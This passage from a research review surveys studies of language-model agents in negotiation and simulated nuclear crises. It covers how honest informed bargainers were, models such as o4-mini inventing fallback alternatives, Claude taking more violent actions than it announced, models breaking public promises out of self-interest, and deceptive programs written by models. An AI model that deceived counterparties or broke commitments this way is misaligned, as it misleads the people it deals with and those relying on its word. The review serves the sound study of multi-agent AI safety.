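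The study tested five models and ran 80 trials per model for each arrangement of who knew what. GPT-5.2 read the messages and rated the informed side's honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, and 4 meant complete helpfulness, even against that side's own interest.

| Model | Share of the gain for an uninformed buyer | Share of the gain for an uninformed seller | Honesty of informed seller | Honesty of informed buyer |
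|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% | 1.25 | 1.23 |

The informed side was usually misleading but got the smaller share, although theory predicts it should get the larger one. In about two-thirds of trials, the uninformed side's first offer was beyond its opponent's true limit, while the informed side opened more modestly and conceded more. A second model that rated the messages ranked the experiments in almost the same order but gave different scores, so the comparisons are more reliable than the exact scores.

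Lying could not achieve much in this setting. The seller's limit for rice was never above $2.10 and the buyer's was never below it, so a fixed price of $2.10 would have been acceptable to every pair. In a real conflict, exaggerated claims can cause a fight, but these agents hardly faced that risk, since at least 97.5% of trials ended in a deal. Training can also change how agents bargain, as the earlier Qwen3-8B example shows.

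*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found a similar weakness in negotiations over several issues. Agents that knew what their counterpart wanted considered it in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. Opening offers largely determined the final agreements. If agents cannot exploit what they know about a counterpart's preferences, the counterpart has less reason to hide them, at least until better models can.

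Some agents also lie about what they will do if the talks fail. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), some models, most often OpenAI's o4-mini, invented alternatives to a deal. An agent with a better alternative needs a better offer before it will agree, so this lie has the same purpose as exaggerating one's strength.

*Who Should Know What?* also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes made the more basic mistake of trying to accept offers that would have lost it money, although it knew its own cost or value. In one negotiation between two copies of the model, the item cost the seller 35 and was worth 41.4 to the buyer, so both could have gained, but a safeguard blocked the trade they agreed on and both got nothing. Participation constraints assume that parties refuse terms worse than their default, so an agent that makes this mistake could join a softening agreement that harms its principal.

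### Announcements and actions in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) compared what models announced with what they then did. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Newer versions have since replaced all three models.

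On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then chose a public announcement and a private action, which did not have to match, from 30 options between total surrender and all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

Announcements matched actions about 70% of the time overall. The rate was 72% to 75% for Claude and GPT-5.2 but only 50% for Gemini. Claude was much less reliable when the stakes were high:

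| Level of violence | Claude did what it announced | Claude did less | Claude did more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High | 40% | 0% | 60% |

In the theory of crisis bargaining, parties usually exaggerate their willingness to fight to get better terms. Claude mostly did the opposite, announcing less than it went on to do. Such understatement makes more sense if surprise matters more than settlement terms, and 86% of these games ended in a knockout.

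GPT-5.2's behaviour depended on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, it usually announced restraint and acted with restraint, and it lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight. In one of these, it mostly held back for 18 turns and then ordered a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had often done less than it announced.

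GPT-5.2 had announced the campaign it ordered on that turn, so the mismatch came from the accident, not a lie. The game also shows why a test of concession equivalence should cover different circumstances. An agent that responds the same way to both kinds of threat when it has plenty of time may not do so as a deadline approaches.

No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which they did 45 times (6.9% of their choices). After nuclear-level actions, opponents became less aggressive only 25% of the time. If agents in real disputes were this reluctant to yield, their demands would often clash, and an agreement to soften conflicts could prevent a lot of damage.

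But the models were playing roles, and Payne's instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, which may explain some of the erratic behaviour. The differences between models could also partly reflect chance, because each pair played only six games.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) likewise concludes that leading models easily break public promises out of self-interest. Announcing a softening agreement would not be enough to make such agents keep it.

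### Agents that write programs and contracts

Readable programs could make such promises binding. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write the programs for games like Tennenholtz's and tested how well the models could predict and classify what other programs would do. Some of the models' programs were cooperative and some deceptive, so the language-model interpreters in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* could well encounter misleading code in practice.

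*Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (2026) studies renegotiable contracts in a hold-up game, in which one party invests in a deal and the other can then take advantage of that investment. One party can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to change the contract, and the agents cannot discuss it freely. The study suggests that renegotiable contracts could be more useful in repeated relationships or with richer bargaining. It does not test the kind of renegotiation programs that DiGiovanni and colleagues propose.

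### Planned tests of SPI-incompatible behaviour

The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to find out whether language models would mistakenly rule out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). DiGiovanni lists two behaviours to look for. A model might make or recommend a commitment that prevents a later SPI, perhaps because a user asked for it, or it might fail to suggest an SPI when one would clearly help.

Other tests would look for errors in the model's reasoning. For example, a model might misidentify an SPI after reading a definition, or reject one because it misunderstands the other party's incentives. It might also be overconfident about questions that experts disagree about, or make a major commitment without looking for alternatives when it has time to.

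The tests would begin with conversations and move on to negotiations in which agents instruct other agents. Later tests could use more realistic simulations, including Project Kahn, the code behind Payne's simulated nuclear crises. DiGiovanni also wants to check whether giving a model material about SPIs to read is enough to improve its behaviour. The plan focuses on clear mistakes because trying to change how models bargain in general could have harmful side effects.

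*Evals for SPI-incompatible behavior and reasoning* announces a guide to this work and invites collaborators to join a private code repository. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* mentions a brief report on the first tests of whether models are willing to make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs. The update gives no figures and says that very limited capacity is slowing the work.

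DiGiovanni's informal impression is that current models mostly reason poorly about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material, though they can help with some tasks. DiGiovanni also thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how much tests on today's models will reveal about future ones.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies offers agents a softening agreement and measures whether they misreport private information to benefit from it. The surrogate-goal experiment had no threatener and no private information. The bargaining studies included private information, but agents that failed to reach a deal lost only the gains from it. Payne's models could suffer a devastating war but had no agreement that would replace it with something less destructive. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on random games involved no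 language models.

Researchers could test the two-strength example directly by telling each agent privately whether it is strong or weak and asking it to report its strength. If both agents claim to be strong, a coin toss could decide the outcome in some trials and a harmless contest in others. The researchers could then see whether weak agents lie in the coin-toss trials and tell the truth in the contest trials, as the earlier calculations predict if the contest is held often enough.

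No study here measures demand inflation either. Researchers could measure it by telling some people that any clash will be harmless, then checking whether they choose more stubborn agents than people who weren't told.
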